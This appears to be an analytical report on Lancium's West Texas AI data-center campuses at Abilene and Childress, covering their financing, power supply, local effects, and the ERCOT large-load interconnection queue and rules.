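Bloomberg's sources had said that Blackstone's money would cover what Lancium needed to bring five sites online by about 2028. Yet Lancium borrowed $600 million within a year and sold a stake to Nvidia the year after. The growth in Lancium's pipeline suggests that it raised more money at least partly because its plans had expanded, though the sites may also have cost more than expected.

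### The 4 GW and the 15 GW, site by site

In May 2025 Lancium owned five sites in West Texas, which it expected to reach 6.1 GW in total. It had approved grid connections for 3.2 GW. The first Abilene data center, Childress and the site near Turkey have the same combined capacity, so the approvals were probably for those three. With Microsoft's data center at Abilene, the total is 4.1 GW, the amount The Information counted as leased.

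Other sources support most of these figures. Epoch AI (2026) expects Microsoft's two buildings to have an IT load of 672 MW, which is consistent with 0.9 GW once cooling is included. QTS (2026) did not give a capacity when it announced the campus near Turkey, but *QTS To Develop 11 Data Centers At Lancium Campus In Hall County* (Oladimeji, 2026) reported a 1 GW grid connection.

| Site | Capacity | Builder | Details |
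|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first data center | 1.2 GW | Crusoe | Eight buildings for Oracle and OpenAI |
| Abilene, adjacent land | 0.9 GW | Crusoe | Two buildings for Microsoft, due in late 2027 |
| Turkey | 1 GW | QTS | Up to 11 buildings on 465 acres |
| Childress | 1 GW | Crusoe | 270 acres, for an unnamed large technology company |
| Shamrock | Not published | None announced | Owned by May 2025 |
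| Junction | Not published | None announced | Owned by May 2025 |

The leases are weaker evidence of broad demand than the total suggests. The only builders are Crusoe and QTS, and Blackstone bought QTS in 2021, so the QTS lease was between related companies.

Much less is known about the 15 GW pipeline. It is probably in addition to the 4 GW, as The Information reported, although Lancium has not made this clear. W.Media's *Lancium partners with NVIDIA to roll out AI platform across its portfolio* (2026) also calls it "a further 15 GW", but it summarizes Lancium's announcement and adds little evidence.

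Most of the pipeline has no published location. The five sites that Lancium owned in 2025 had room for about 2 GW beyond the current leases, assuming the 6.1 GW plan already included the land for Microsoft. That leaves about 13 GW unaccounted for if the pipeline is separate from the leases, or 9 GW if it includes them.

Some of the missing capacity may be in the Texas Panhandle. In its 2025 slides, Lancium proposed about 1,000 miles of new high-voltage lines there to supply 24 GW of data centers, and the map included Turkey and Shamrock. The Brattle Group, a consultancy that Lancium hired, estimated that the lines would cost $8.7 billion. It also found that they would raise transmission rates for other customers unless they attracted about 18 GW of new demand. Any planned capacity that needs these lines depends on regulators approving them and utilities building them, even if Lancium already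 owns the land.

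## The Abilene campus

Abilene is the only one of Lancium's AI campuses with computers running. Its eight buildings for Oracle and OpenAI were probably all operating by early November 2026, and Crusoe is building two larger ones next door for Microsoft.

### From scrubland to 400,000 chips

The land was mesquite scrub when Lancium chose it. In 2021 Lancium brought more than 800 acres inside the city limits, according to *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), an award entry from the Development Corporation of Abilene, the city's business recruitment agency. This made the site subject to city property tax, which the city could then discount. The initial plan was small compared with what followed. It called for $2.4 billion in spending over 20 years by Lancium and its customers, and 57 full-time jobs, according to TEDC (2021), an announcement carried by the Texas Economic Development Council.

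Lancium built a 200 MW substation in 2022, two years before it had an AI tenant. The city and county agreed to a larger development in June 2024 (Development Corporation of Abilene, 2024), and Crusoe began clearing land for two buildings at about the same time. Local officials had approved six more buildings by March 2025.

Crusoe had planned to power up the first two buildings in the first half of 2025 and finish the rest by mid-2026, according to DCD, a data center news site. It missed both dates by some months. On 30 September 2025 it announced that the first phase was live, but Epoch AI concluded from a satellite image that only one building was finished, because trucks and construction equipment were still around the other. The first building still took only 16 months from land clearing to full operation. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*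 calls the first phase the fastest build Cleanview has measured, though it uses Crusoe's date for both buildings.

The table combines Epoch AI's dates and power estimates with Crusoe's figure of 50,000 chips per building.

| Date | Buildings running | IT load | Total with cooling | Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 147 MW | 50,000 |
| Late December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 294 MW | 100,000 |
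| Late May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 588 MW | 200,000 |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 882 MW | 300,000 |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 (estimate) | 824 MW | 1,176 MW | 400,000 |

Oracle's chip deliveries fit this timeline. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, as saying that Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene in its latest quarter, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before. That makes about 200,000 in six months, enough for four buildings. Epoch AI also has four buildings starting up over roughly the same period. Magouyrk also said that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, was trained at Abilene.

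The power figures are maximums. If large sites use 60–80% of their maximum power on average, as Epoch AI assumes, the average draw of the eight buildings together would be between 700 and 940 MW.

### Stargate and the owners at Abilene

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, and its backers said they would spend $500 billion over four years. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* gives the goal as 10 GW of computing capacity in several states, with about an eighth of it at Abilene. Crusoe had by then been working at Abilene for seven months. DCD reported that the original plan was for Oracle to lease the site and sublet it to Microsoft, which would make it available to OpenAI. Oracle now serves OpenAI directly.

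Stargate is a program of many separate contracts, and no single Stargate company owns the campus. SoftBank, one of its three founding partners, owns none of the computers at Abilene.

| Part of the campus | Owner | Tenant or user | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and substations | Lancium | Crusoe | Blackstone, $600 million of debt, now Nvidia |
| Eight buildings | Venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Oracle | $9.6 billion of debt, $5 billion of equity |
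| Computers in those buildings | Oracle | OpenAI | Oracle's own cash, share sales and customer prepayments |
| Two buildings under construction | Not announced (Crusoe is the developer) | Microsoft | Not announced |

Lenders financed the eight buildings in stages. Sacra describes a $7.1 billion construction loan, led by JPMorgan, for the six buildings of the second phase. If that loan is part of the $9.6 billion total, about $2.5 billion went to the first two buildings, and lenders provided roughly $1.2 billion per building in both phases.

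Oracle's part is harder to isolate because Oracle raises money for the whole company. In the quarter when it delivered the 131,000 GPUs, it spent $28.45 billion on capital projects company-wide, or $17.97 billion after customers' prepayments. Its free cash flow, the money left from operations after such spending, was about −$5.4 billion, and it raised $20 billion by selling shares. Abilene received about two-fifths of the GPUs Oracle delivered over that period.

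Epoch AI puts the total cost of the eight buildings and their computers at $31.2 billion, while the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) gives $47 billion. The agency did not break down its figure, which may include replacement chips, since the accompanying tax estimates run for 20 years.

The Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association also has a role in the power supply. In June 2025 it took over an air permit for the site, according to *Change of Name/Ownership* (2025), a form filed with the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's environmental regulator. The association's general counsel used a Crusoe email address, so Crusoe is evidently closely involved in running the association.

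### Where the electricity comes from

The campus has two substations, the original 200 MW one and a second of 1 GW. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) credits both to Lancium. Together they match the 1.2 GW that the eight buildings need at full load. Epoch AI judged the 200 MW substation, which Lancium had expanded in 2024, sufficient for the first two buildings. In satellite images, the 1 GW substation looked nearly finished in January 2026 and complete in July, but the images cannot show how much power is flowing through it.

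Crusoe also finished a gas plant of about 360 MW on the site in January 2026. It has ten turbines, five from GE Vernova and five from Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar company. The permit application describes a simple-cycle plant with no connection to the public grid, according to Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers. A simple-cycle plant can start quickly but burns more gas per megawatt-hour than a plant that also uses its exhaust heat to generate electricity.

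Oracle and OpenAI have described this plant differently. Oracle (2025), a fact sheet, said that the campus would draw mainly on the grid and that the turbines would "ultimately" provide backup power. But O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying on a 2025 visit, "We're burning gas to run this data center." Both accounts could be true at different times, since Cleanview suggests that the turbines may have supplied the computers until the larger grid connection was ready. Now that both substations appear complete, the campus should not need the gas plant for normal operation, but the permits allow Crusoe to run it continuously.

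The site has permits for 62 diesel generators, although Oracle's fact sheet presented the turbines as a cleaner alternative to diesel.

Cleanview lists only gas turbines as generating equipment at the first campus. The renewable energy that Oracle mentions comes from wind and solar farms elsewhere on the grid. At the Microsoft campus, Crusoe (2026) plans to build a battery system alongside a 900 MW power plant large enough to supply the whole campus.

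Crusoe ordered 29 GE Vernova turbines in 2024 and 2025, with a total capacity of nearly 1 GW. Only five are running at the first plant. The other 24 are more likely for the Microsoft campus next door, because they would produce about 830 MW, close to what Crusoe plans there. Cleanview instead infers that most or all of the 29 may be for the OpenAI campus.

Crusoe still needs permission for more turbines at Abilene, and TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* describes a pending request to add equipment there. Stan (2026), in *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision*, reported that a state permit freeze could push a decision on a different gas-powered Microsoft site in West Texas into 2027. It is unclear whether the freeze affects Crusoe's application.

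### The expansion that OpenAI and Oracle dropped

Microsoft's buildings stand on land that Crusoe had hoped to use for more OpenAI capacity. On 6 March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that Oracle and OpenAI had abandoned those plans. According to Insurance Journal (2026), which carried the story, the talks began in mid-2025 and aimed to expand the campus from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW. Tom's Hardware puts the abandoned capacity at 600 MW. That is compatible with the planned increase of about 800 MW if 600 MW is the IT load, since cooling would bring the total to about 840 MW.

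OpenAI's infrastructure chief, Sachin Katti, confirmed the decision, writing that the company had considered expanding Abilene but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations." Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the process had involved difficulties over financing and frequent changes in OpenAI's forecasts of its needs. They also said that cold weather earlier that winter had disabled some of the liquid cooling machinery and put buildings offline for days, which strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe. Both companies replied that their relationship was strong, and Oracle denied that any planned capacity at the site was late.

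Crusoe had started clearing the land in November 2025 and now had no tenant for the site. According to the same sources, Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped recruit Meta because it wanted its own chips in the new buildings rather than AMD's. Meta had agreed only the month before to install 6 GW of AMD equipment. Nvidia did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and what happened to the deposit is not public.

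Three weeks later Crusoe announced that the tenant would be Microsoft. Each of its two buildings will have an IT load of 336 MW, more than three times that of a building on the first campus. Crusoe expects to connect the first one to power in mid-2027. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* gives opening dates of September and November, based on completion dates in regulatory filings. Epoch AI also expects Microsoft to fill the buildings with Nvidia's Rubin chips.

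If the report is correct, Nvidia's $150 million deposit was small compared with the profit it could make from the site. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, the Microsoft buildings would need about $17.5 billion of equipment. If Nvidia received all of that at its 75% gross margin, its gross profit would be about $13 billion. The deposit is just over 1% of that, so it would have been worth paying, even if Nvidia never got it back, provided it raised the chance of winning the site by a little more than one percentage point.

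The episode is the clearest evidence that Nvidia cares who occupies a data center, and it came five months before the reported Lancium deal. A stake in the landowner lasts longer than a deposit, which can hold one site for a limited time. But Nvidia did not get the tenant it had courted, and Microsoft, a large customer, might have chosen Nvidia's chips without encouragement.

Meta became a Crusoe customer anyway. In June it signed up for 1.6 GW of data center capacity at two other sites, in Warrenton, Missouri, and Childress, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe обеспечит Meta 1,6 ГВт новых мощностей ЦОД* (2026). The Childress campus is also on Lancium's land. Nvidia's introduction may have helped, but none of the companies has described how the agreement came about.

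### Taxes and jobs

The city gave the project an 85% discount on property tax. To qualify, the developers must invest at least $2.4 billion and create 357 full-time jobs paying at least $57,600 a year, according to Best of AI's *Crusoe's Project Stargate data center tax break in Abilene, Texas* (2025), a summary of reporting by Business Insider. Sources differ on how long the tax breaks last. KTTZ's *Panel tackles persistent concerns around Abilene's AI boom* (2026) describes a 20-year abatement from Taylor County, while Save Abilene's *Abilene, Texas*, an unsigned campaign page, lists ten years for both the city and the county.

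The Development Corporation of Abilene estimates that the eight buildings will still bring in $22.6 million a year for the city and $18 million for the county, equal to 32% and 25%, respectively, of their budgeted property tax revenue for 2025. Oracle expects Abilene to gain about $30 million a year, but its figure also counts the benefit from the influx of workers.

The size of the discount depends on how the agency made its estimates. If $22.6 million and $18 million are the 15% that remains to be paid, the full bills would total about $271 million, and the discount would be worth about $230 million a year, over five times what the city and county would receive. They would have lost that money only if the developers would have come without the tax break. Lancium had other reasons to choose Abilene, including nearby wind and solar farms, but local officials thought they had to compete. The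 Texas Observer quotes Robert Hanna, the former city manager, as saying that Abilene has to "scratch and fight for everything good that comes our way."

Residents have protested against the discount and the secrecy of the negotiations. At a public meeting in September 2026, one held a sign reading "No More Backroom Data Center Deals." Phil Crowley, who heads the county government, replied that Texas counties have little power over data centers and that an abatement agreement is their only way to impose conditions. Tax revenue will also depend on how the authorities value the property. Save Abilene says that Oracle has protested a $200 million valuation to try to lower it.

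The number of permanent jobs is small for the money involved, and estimates of it vary:

- 357 in the tax agreement
- about 300 in an account by Construction Owners, an industry publication
- 400 according to the Development Corporation of Abilene, or 50 per building
- 1,000 according to Oracle

The agency's figures work out to one job for every $118 million invested. Construction has provided far more jobs, 9,000 by Oracle's count. Construction Owners reported that sales tax revenue had at times risen by double-digit percentages as these workers spent money in the city.

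### Rents

The same workers also need housing. KTTZ's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026) reports that rent averaged almost $2,600 a month in August, up nearly 50% in a year and higher than in Austin. Abilene Christian University said in June that more than 100 incoming students had nowhere to live. Michael Prado, a case manager at the shelter Abilene Hope Haven, said finding someone permanent housing used to take just over a month and can now take up to six.

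The data centers are not the only cause. Abilene already had too few homes for its three universities and an Air Force base, and Prado himself was unsure how much to blame the project. At the September meeting, George P. Bush, a former state land commissioner, argued that politicians were unfairly blaming data centers for price rises that also reflected the war with Iran. But the war does not explain why rents in Abilene rose so much faster than in most places. The city has sped up approval of new housing and allowed several new RV parks. Google, which sent a representative to the meeting, has given $50,000 to help homeless people in Abilene, and the audience reacted angrily to the amount.

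Misty Mayo, who runs the development corporation, says new tax revenue is paying for roads and helping the schools and downtown. Lexi Smith, whose family lives across the street from the campus, says no amount of money would make up for the traffic, damaged roads and dirtier air. Some of the pressure on rents should ease when the builders leave, though the Microsoft project will need workers until late 2027.

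### Water and air

The campus uses much less water than many residents fear. Its cooling water circulates through sealed pipes, and fans in the chillers release the heat to the air without evaporating any water. Crusoe says the first filling takes one million gallons of city water per building, or eight million in total. It compares this with a year's use by one large office building. Oracle estimates that maintenance will take another 12,625 gallons per building each year, or about 100,000 for all eight. These are company figures, but the low annual use is plausible for a system that does not evaporate water.

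Texas may be underestimating how much water data centers will need. The Austin Chronicle reported a warning that the state's 2027 water plan leaves data centers out of its projections, which could make it harder for towns that welcome them to get new supplies. The warning matters more for campuses that cool by evaporation than for Abilene.

Air pollution is a more serious objection. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, an investigation published with WIRED, found that the permits for the ten turbines and 62 diesel generators allow more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year and 1,000 tons of other harmful pollutants. The greenhouse gas limit is close to what the gas plant would emit at full power all year, since it would generate about 3.2 million megawatt-hours and a plant of this type emits roughly half a ton of carbon dioxide for each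 one. If Crusoe uses the turbines only for backup, as it told Floodlight it will, emissions should be far lower. Running them at full power for 500 hours a year would produce about 90,000 tons.

Floodlight's thermal camera showed one of the ten turbines operating in late March 2026. This could have been a test or normal generation, and the image cannot show how often Crusoe runs the turbines.

Omaira Garcia, an Air Force veteran, lives about 500 yards from the gas plant. She told Floodlight that she learned of the project only after construction began, and that she later put her house up for sale but got no offers. Crusoe had obtained its first permits through a simplified process that requires no public notice or environmental study. The following year it applied for a major permit covering 41 more turbines and 18 more generators. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the federal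 Environmental Protection Agency, said all of this belonged in one application and splitting it up could violate federal policy.

It is hard to establish whether Crusoe planned the additional turbines from the start. Its talks with Oracle and OpenAI about expanding the campus began in mid-2025, after it had its first permits, which is some evidence that it decided on them later. James Doty, who monitored air quality for the TCEQ for nearly 30 years, doubts that it did. Crusoe said it takes "quality-of-life concerns seriously" and pointed to the fire trucks, school expansions and road improvements that its investment is helping to fund. The TCEQ said it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules, including those on public participation. The application for the 41 turbines does require an environmental review and a public comment period.

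## The Childress campus and the queue for electricity in Texas

Lancium and Crusoe announced a second joint campus on 15 July 2026, in Childress County at the edge of the Texas Panhandle. As at Abilene, Lancium is providing the land and power, and Crusoe the data center. Crusoe plans solar panels and batteries on the site and expects more than 100 permanent jobs.

The companies gave the size as 1 GW, but the web address of a DCD report on the announcement contains the figure 1.4 GW. The larger number may be left over from an early headline, since ServerNews' *Crusoe и Lancium построят в Техасе очередной гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД* (2026), which summarized the report two days later, gives one gigawatt. Crusoe describes the 1 GW as grid-connected capacity, and Baxtel's *Crusoe* lists a 1 GW connection that ERCOT has approved, so the 1.4 GW is unlikely to be a 1 GW IT load plus Epoch AI's usual 40%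 allowance for cooling and losses. If 1 GW is the campus total and cooling takes the same share as at Crusoe's two Abilene data centers, Childress will have an IT load of 700–750 MW.

Construction seems to have begun on time. Crusoe planned to start in the third quarter, and Baxtel dates the start of the first building to July. That date may come from a state filing rather than from observed work, because Crusoe registered all three Childress buildings with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation in September, and developers enter their own schedules in those filings. The first building covers about 806,000 square feet, and Crusoe aims to complete it in February 2028. Another AI campus, owned by the former Bitcoin miner IREN, is about a mile and a half away, so the two will compete for capacity on the same part of the grid.

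### From request to live connection

Before a campus this large can connect directly to the high-voltage transmission network, ERCOT and the local utility, which at Childress is AEP Texas, have to find out whether the network can supply it. Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), a 2025 state law, set standards for connecting sites with a peak demand of 75 MW or more. In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), which regulates electricity, approved a new study process that ERCOT had designed.

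Under SB 6, a developer has to pay at least $100,000 for the first study, prove that it controls the site and make a financial commitment. It also has to disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to drop this one. AEP Texas also asks for construction funding upfront, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. At Epoch AI's rates, Childress would cost about $27 billion including its computers, so the construction funding and financial commitment matter more than a $100,000 fee, which deters only the least serious applicants.

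ERCOT used to study projects one at a time. It had designed that process for 40 to 50 projects, but received 225 new requests in 2025, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. For example, if the lines serving an area can carry another 1,000 MW and three campuses each ask for 500 MW, each campus fits when ERCOT studies it alone, but the three together need 1,500 MW. When the third request arrives, the earlier studies are out of date and ERCOT has to repeat them.

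ERCOT now studies projects together. ERCOT (2026), an explainer on the new process, describes how the grid operator sorts applicants to the first group, Batch Zero. A project that completed its studies under the old rules can enter as "base load", which preserves the capacity those studies gave it. A less advanced project enters as "studied load" and may get all the capacity it requested, part of it, or none until a later batch. The rest have to wait for Batch 1.

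| Step | What happens | Timing for Batch Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer submits studies and documents through its utility | By 10 July 2026 |
| Classification | ERCOT sorts projects into base load, studied load and excluded | Conditional results on 3 September 2026 |
| Joint study | ERCOT works out how much power each site can have | Results by 9 April 2027 |
| Commitment | The developer posts financial security and proves site control | Planned for June 2027 |
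| Transmission plan | ERCOT publishes the upgrades the grid needs | Fall 2027 |
| Construction and energizing | The utility builds the upgrades, and ERCOT approves the site to draw power | Varies by site |

Childress should qualify as base load, since ERCOT had already approved its connection. Lancium's 15 GW pipeline is harder to classify. The Information reported that AEP had completed the required studies, but a utility's study does not reserve capacity unless ERCOT accepts it. ERCOT sent its classifications to the utilities, but nobody has published those for Lancium's sites.

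ERCOT also wants to know how a data center behaves during a grid disturbance. If the voltage dips for a fraction of a second, a site's protective equipment may immediately switch the computers to backup power. The grid then loses hundreds of megawatts of demand, which can upset its balance much as losing a power plant would. Data Center Frontier reports that ERCOT found four groups of large users that could together drop more than 3.2 GW in this way. Applicants therefore have to provide computer models of their equipment, and ERCOT has proposed that they check these models against hardware tests.

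### The governor's audit

Governor Abbott's order of 3 August disrupted the timetable by requiring ERCOT and the PUCT to verify each project's ownership, public incentives, power and water needs, and effects on the community before letting it advance. ERCOT missed its 7 August deadline for classifying projects and sent out conditional results in September. Its *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) warns that a project can lose its place if it fails verification or leaves faults in its models uncorrected.

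About 300 projects in Batch Zero were to wait until mid-December, Inside Climate News reported in *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. The audit extends beyond that group, since its survey alone was to cover more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). In August, the law firm Gibson Dunn noted in *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* that the April 2027 date for study results had not changed.

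In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) described this as the latest in a series of efforts to slow data centers before the November election. State regulators resumed their reviews two weeks after the election, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (Scripps News, 2026). Any delay the freeze caused to Crusoe's application for more turbines at Abilene has therefore ended.

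### Payments and shut-off duties

The PUCT proposed a much larger financial commitment in July 2026. According to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*, a large user would owe 240 monthly payments based on the greater of its contracted peak demand and its actual demand. Payments would start once the transmission capacity was available, even if the data center was not finished. Utilities would no longer be allowed to spread the cost of connecting large users across everyone's transmission rates.

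At the 2024 transmission rate of $66.80 per kilowatt, a 1 GW campus would owe roughly $67 million a year, or about $1.3 billion over the 20 years. If the new payments replace the existing transmission charge, a large user could no longer save money by shutting down at the four summer peaks, as Bitcoin miners could. The rule would also make it very expensive to reserve capacity and leave it unused.

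SB 6 also requires large users that connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when ERCOT orders outages to protect the grid. Before ordering outages in an emergency, ERCOT can tell sites with enough backup generation to use it or reduce their demand. The law directs ERCOT to create a service that pays large users to cut consumption.

Data centers are not always paid for cutting their power use. Crusoe has two data centers that share a connection with the Goodnight wind farm, and the PUCT approved the second, a 260 MW site, on 24 July. It required both sites to shut down when ERCOT tells them to, and barred them from selling those reductions in demand through any demand response program. Crusoe objected that the two sites would have to cut 525.5 MW of demand to protect the output of a wind farm that produces at most 265.5 MW. The commission replied that both sites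 draw on the same wind farm, so shutting down only one would not keep the wind farm's output available to the grid.

ERCOT's new process has two shortcuts for sites that put less strain on the grid. In the first, a campus builds its own power supply and asks for a smaller connection. A 1 GW campus with 400 MW of dependable generation, for example, might need only 600 MW from the grid. In the second, the campus lets ERCOT reduce its demand automatically when local lines are overloaded, and in return can start using some of the capacity before the utility finishes the upgrades. Lancium has an advantage here because its software has adjusted demand on ERCOT's instructions since 2020.

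### Which step would count as a "grid hookup"

The extra $1 billion from Nvidia depends partly on "grid hookups", which could refer to several steps. The most plausible is a signed interconnection agreement backed by the developer's financial commitment. An allocation becomes firm capacity at that point, according to *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process* on lli-radar, a website that tracks ERCOT's rules. The agreement would also be a dated document that both Nvidia and Lancium could check. A place in Batch Zero would give Nvidia little protection, since the project could still get no capacity.

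If Nvidia had insisted on a live connection, Lancium might have had to wait for years. A campus that needs new long-distance lines depends on projects like one from the Texas utility Oncor, which applied in December 2025 to build about 180 miles of high-voltage line. Utility Dive reported that Oncor expected to switch it on by December 2028. In May 2026, ERCOT had $29 billion of proposed transmission improvements under review and had endorsed $4.9 billion since January, according to its *System Planning Monthly Status Update* (2026).

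If a signed agreement is enough, some of Lancium's next campuses could qualify in mid-2027.

### Why the queue is so long

The latest total for ERCOT's large-load queue is 474 GW, from Abbott's order in August. That is more than five times the grid's record demand, and data centers account for about 90% of the queue, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects*. The queue stood at 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*.

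The most recent breakdown by stage is from April 2026, when the total was 445.8 GW.

| Stage | Capacity | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under review by ERCOT | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Requirements met, but not approved to energize | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to energize, but not operating | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

So about 2% of the capacity had ERCOT's approval to draw power, and nearly two-thirds of that was in use. The amount in use is the least certain figure. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* gives 3.9 GW for March, although the sources nearly agree on approved capacity. The counting method may explain some of the difference, because ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) adds up each site's highest consumption to date, even if the sites peaked at different times.

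Developers could not build everything in the queue. The data centers in it would cost roughly $12 trillion, including their computers, based on Epoch AI's cost figures. They would also have about ten times the capacity of all the AI data centers now running worldwide, judging from Epoch AI's database.

Many of the requests are duplicates. A company that wants one 500 MW data center may request connections at four sites, adding 2,000 MW to the queue, and build at whichever is ready first. Two landowners hoping to attract the same tenant may each file a request. Other applicants have neither a tenant nor the money to build, but hope to sell the site once it has a connection. A request costs them little compared with the value of land approved for a connection. Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reported that large cloud companies appeared to account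 for many of these "phantom" requests by shopping for several sites at once.

The disclosure rule in SB 6 should help ERCOT find duplicate requests, and the financial commitments should make developers drop some of them. ERCOT considered discounting the queue based on the share of past computing projects that were energized on schedule. It instead recommended that transmission planners use the projects that qualify for Batch Zero.

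Even a contract with the utility does not guarantee electricity by a given date. AEP Texas said in its first-quarter results that it had contracts for 41 GW of new demand through 2030, 88% of it from data centers and cryptocurrency miners, but that the timing depended on the availability of resources. The grid also needs enough generation to supply these customers. ERCOT gained about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025 and expected another 9 GW in early 2026, which is a lot for one state but far less than AEP Texas's contracts alone would eventually require.

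### Is electricity the main limit on AI construction?

In many places, electricity is the main limit on how soon a new site can open, but the evidence that it limits total AI capacity is weaker.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his company might have chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. He was describing a shortage of buildings as well as electricity, but a company would not leave expensive chips unused if it had an easy alternative.

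New power plants are also slow to reach the grid. Interconnection.fyi looked at 18 U.S. projects, mostly batteries, that had recently signed connection agreements and found they had typically waited 3.4 years. Prices have done little so far to speed up the process. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states, including Ohio, pays power plants to be available in future years. Its latest auction, for 2028–29, reached the price cap for the third year running but fell 6.8 GW short of what the grid needs. Only 525 MW of new or upgraded generation won contracts. This is good evidence of scarcity over the next two or three years, but because the price was capped, it doesn't reveal how much supply a higher price would attract.

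Equipment is also scarce. Energy Central reported that developers had withdrawn about 35% of the gas plants proposed under a Texas subsidized financing program, partly because of turbine shortages. Large transformers have taken two years or more to arrive, so a developer may have to order them before it has a tenant.

Epoch AI has argued that power is costly but obtainable, because AI companies can use on-site gas, batteries and flexible demand while they wait for a grid connection. The costs at Childress show why they would be willing to pay more for power. A 1 GW campus running at 70% of capacity would use about 6 million megawatt-hours a year, which would cost around $300 million at an illustrative $50 per megawatt-hour. The computers would cost about $18 billion and the rest of the campus about $8 billion. Spread over five and 15 years respectively, that comes to $4.2 billion a year before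 interest. Electricity would make up about 7% of the combined annual cost, so doubling its price would raise that cost by about 7%.

Waiting costs much more. Analysts expected Abilene to earn Oracle over $10 billion a year, which would be about $8 billion for a campus the size of Childress. Paying an extra $300 million a year for power to open a year earlier is an easy choice, as long as there are customers for the computing. This probably explains why Crusoe bought turbines for Abilene before the larger grid connection was ready, and why Microsoft offered, according to Utility Dive, to fund all the energy infrastructure for a 2 GW data center in Pecos, Texas.

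But one company's success does not show that every company could do the same. If factories can make only so many turbines a year, a company that pays more to get one sooner delays another buyer. Total supply grows only when manufacturers expand or buyers switch to other equipment. Developers expect some growth. Gas projects in the country's connection queues rose 54% in a year to 306 GW, and New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* counted 17 new gas plants applying in Texas within 60 days. But these queues also include projects that nobody will build.

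Flexible demand avoids part of the shortage because a grid is full for only a small number of hours each year. A data center that uses batteries or reduces its computing during those hours can connect without waiting for as many new lines and power plants. Trials of flexible computing suggest that AI sites can do this. The obstacle is mostly commercial, because tenants that have paid for expensive chips want to use them all the time.

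Lancium's campuses give some evidence that electricity is not the main limit. At Abilene, the 200 MW substation and the 360 MW gas plant were finished by January 2026. Together they could supply almost four buildings, but only two were running, and the next two did not start until late May. Construction, cooling problems or chip deliveries must have caused at least part of that delay, unless the gas plant or the substation was not fully available.

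By May 2025, Lancium probably had approval to connect to the grid at Childress, more than a year before it announced a campus there. Work on transmission lines may have taken some of that time, but Lancium also needed a tenant. Few developers have an approved connection before they have a tenant. Lancium is valuable to Nvidia partly because it applied for its connections so early.

### Chips, money and local opposition

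If electricity were the only limit, chips would pile up in warehouses and Nvidia would have to cut its prices. Its gross margin of about 75% suggests this is not happening on a large scale, though the margin also reflects a lack of strong competitors. Nvidia reserves memory and chip packaging from its suppliers well ahead of demand, which it would hardly need to do if they were plentiful. Chips and power can be scarce at the same time, and a company may have GPUs waiting for one delayed building while another stands finished but empty.

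A site with power also needs a customer whose credit will satisfy lenders. Collins (2026) reports in *Crusoe said it had "paused" a plan* that Crusoe put a Wyoming data center on hold after failing to win customers including Google. This was probably the 1.8 GW campus near Cheyenne that Crusoe announced in July 2025. At Abilene, talks between Oracle and OpenAI about more capacity ended partly over financing, though Crusoe went on to build on the same land for Microsoft. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026), which covers a group of deals from late 2026, treats customer commitments and finance as requirements alongside power. For young AI companies, finance may well be harder to obtain than power. Microsoft and Meta can pay for construction from their own profits, so power and equipment are more likely to hold them back.

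Local opposition is growing, but towns often have little say over data centers. Ross, a small town near Waco, has no authority over a $10 billion data center planned next door (Goldman, 2026, *Two mayors, one $10 billion AI data center, and a growing divide*). States have more power, and on 14 July New York paused environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, for up to a year.

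The pause in Texas affects far more capacity. The research firm BNEF estimated that it could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost them up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). At the upper figure, that is about $300 million per gigawatt, or roughly 1% of what it costs to build and equip the same capacity. An AI company could easily afford this, but it cannot pay for an earlier connection while the audit lasts.

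## Nvidia's DSX designs: more chips per megawatt and adjustable demand

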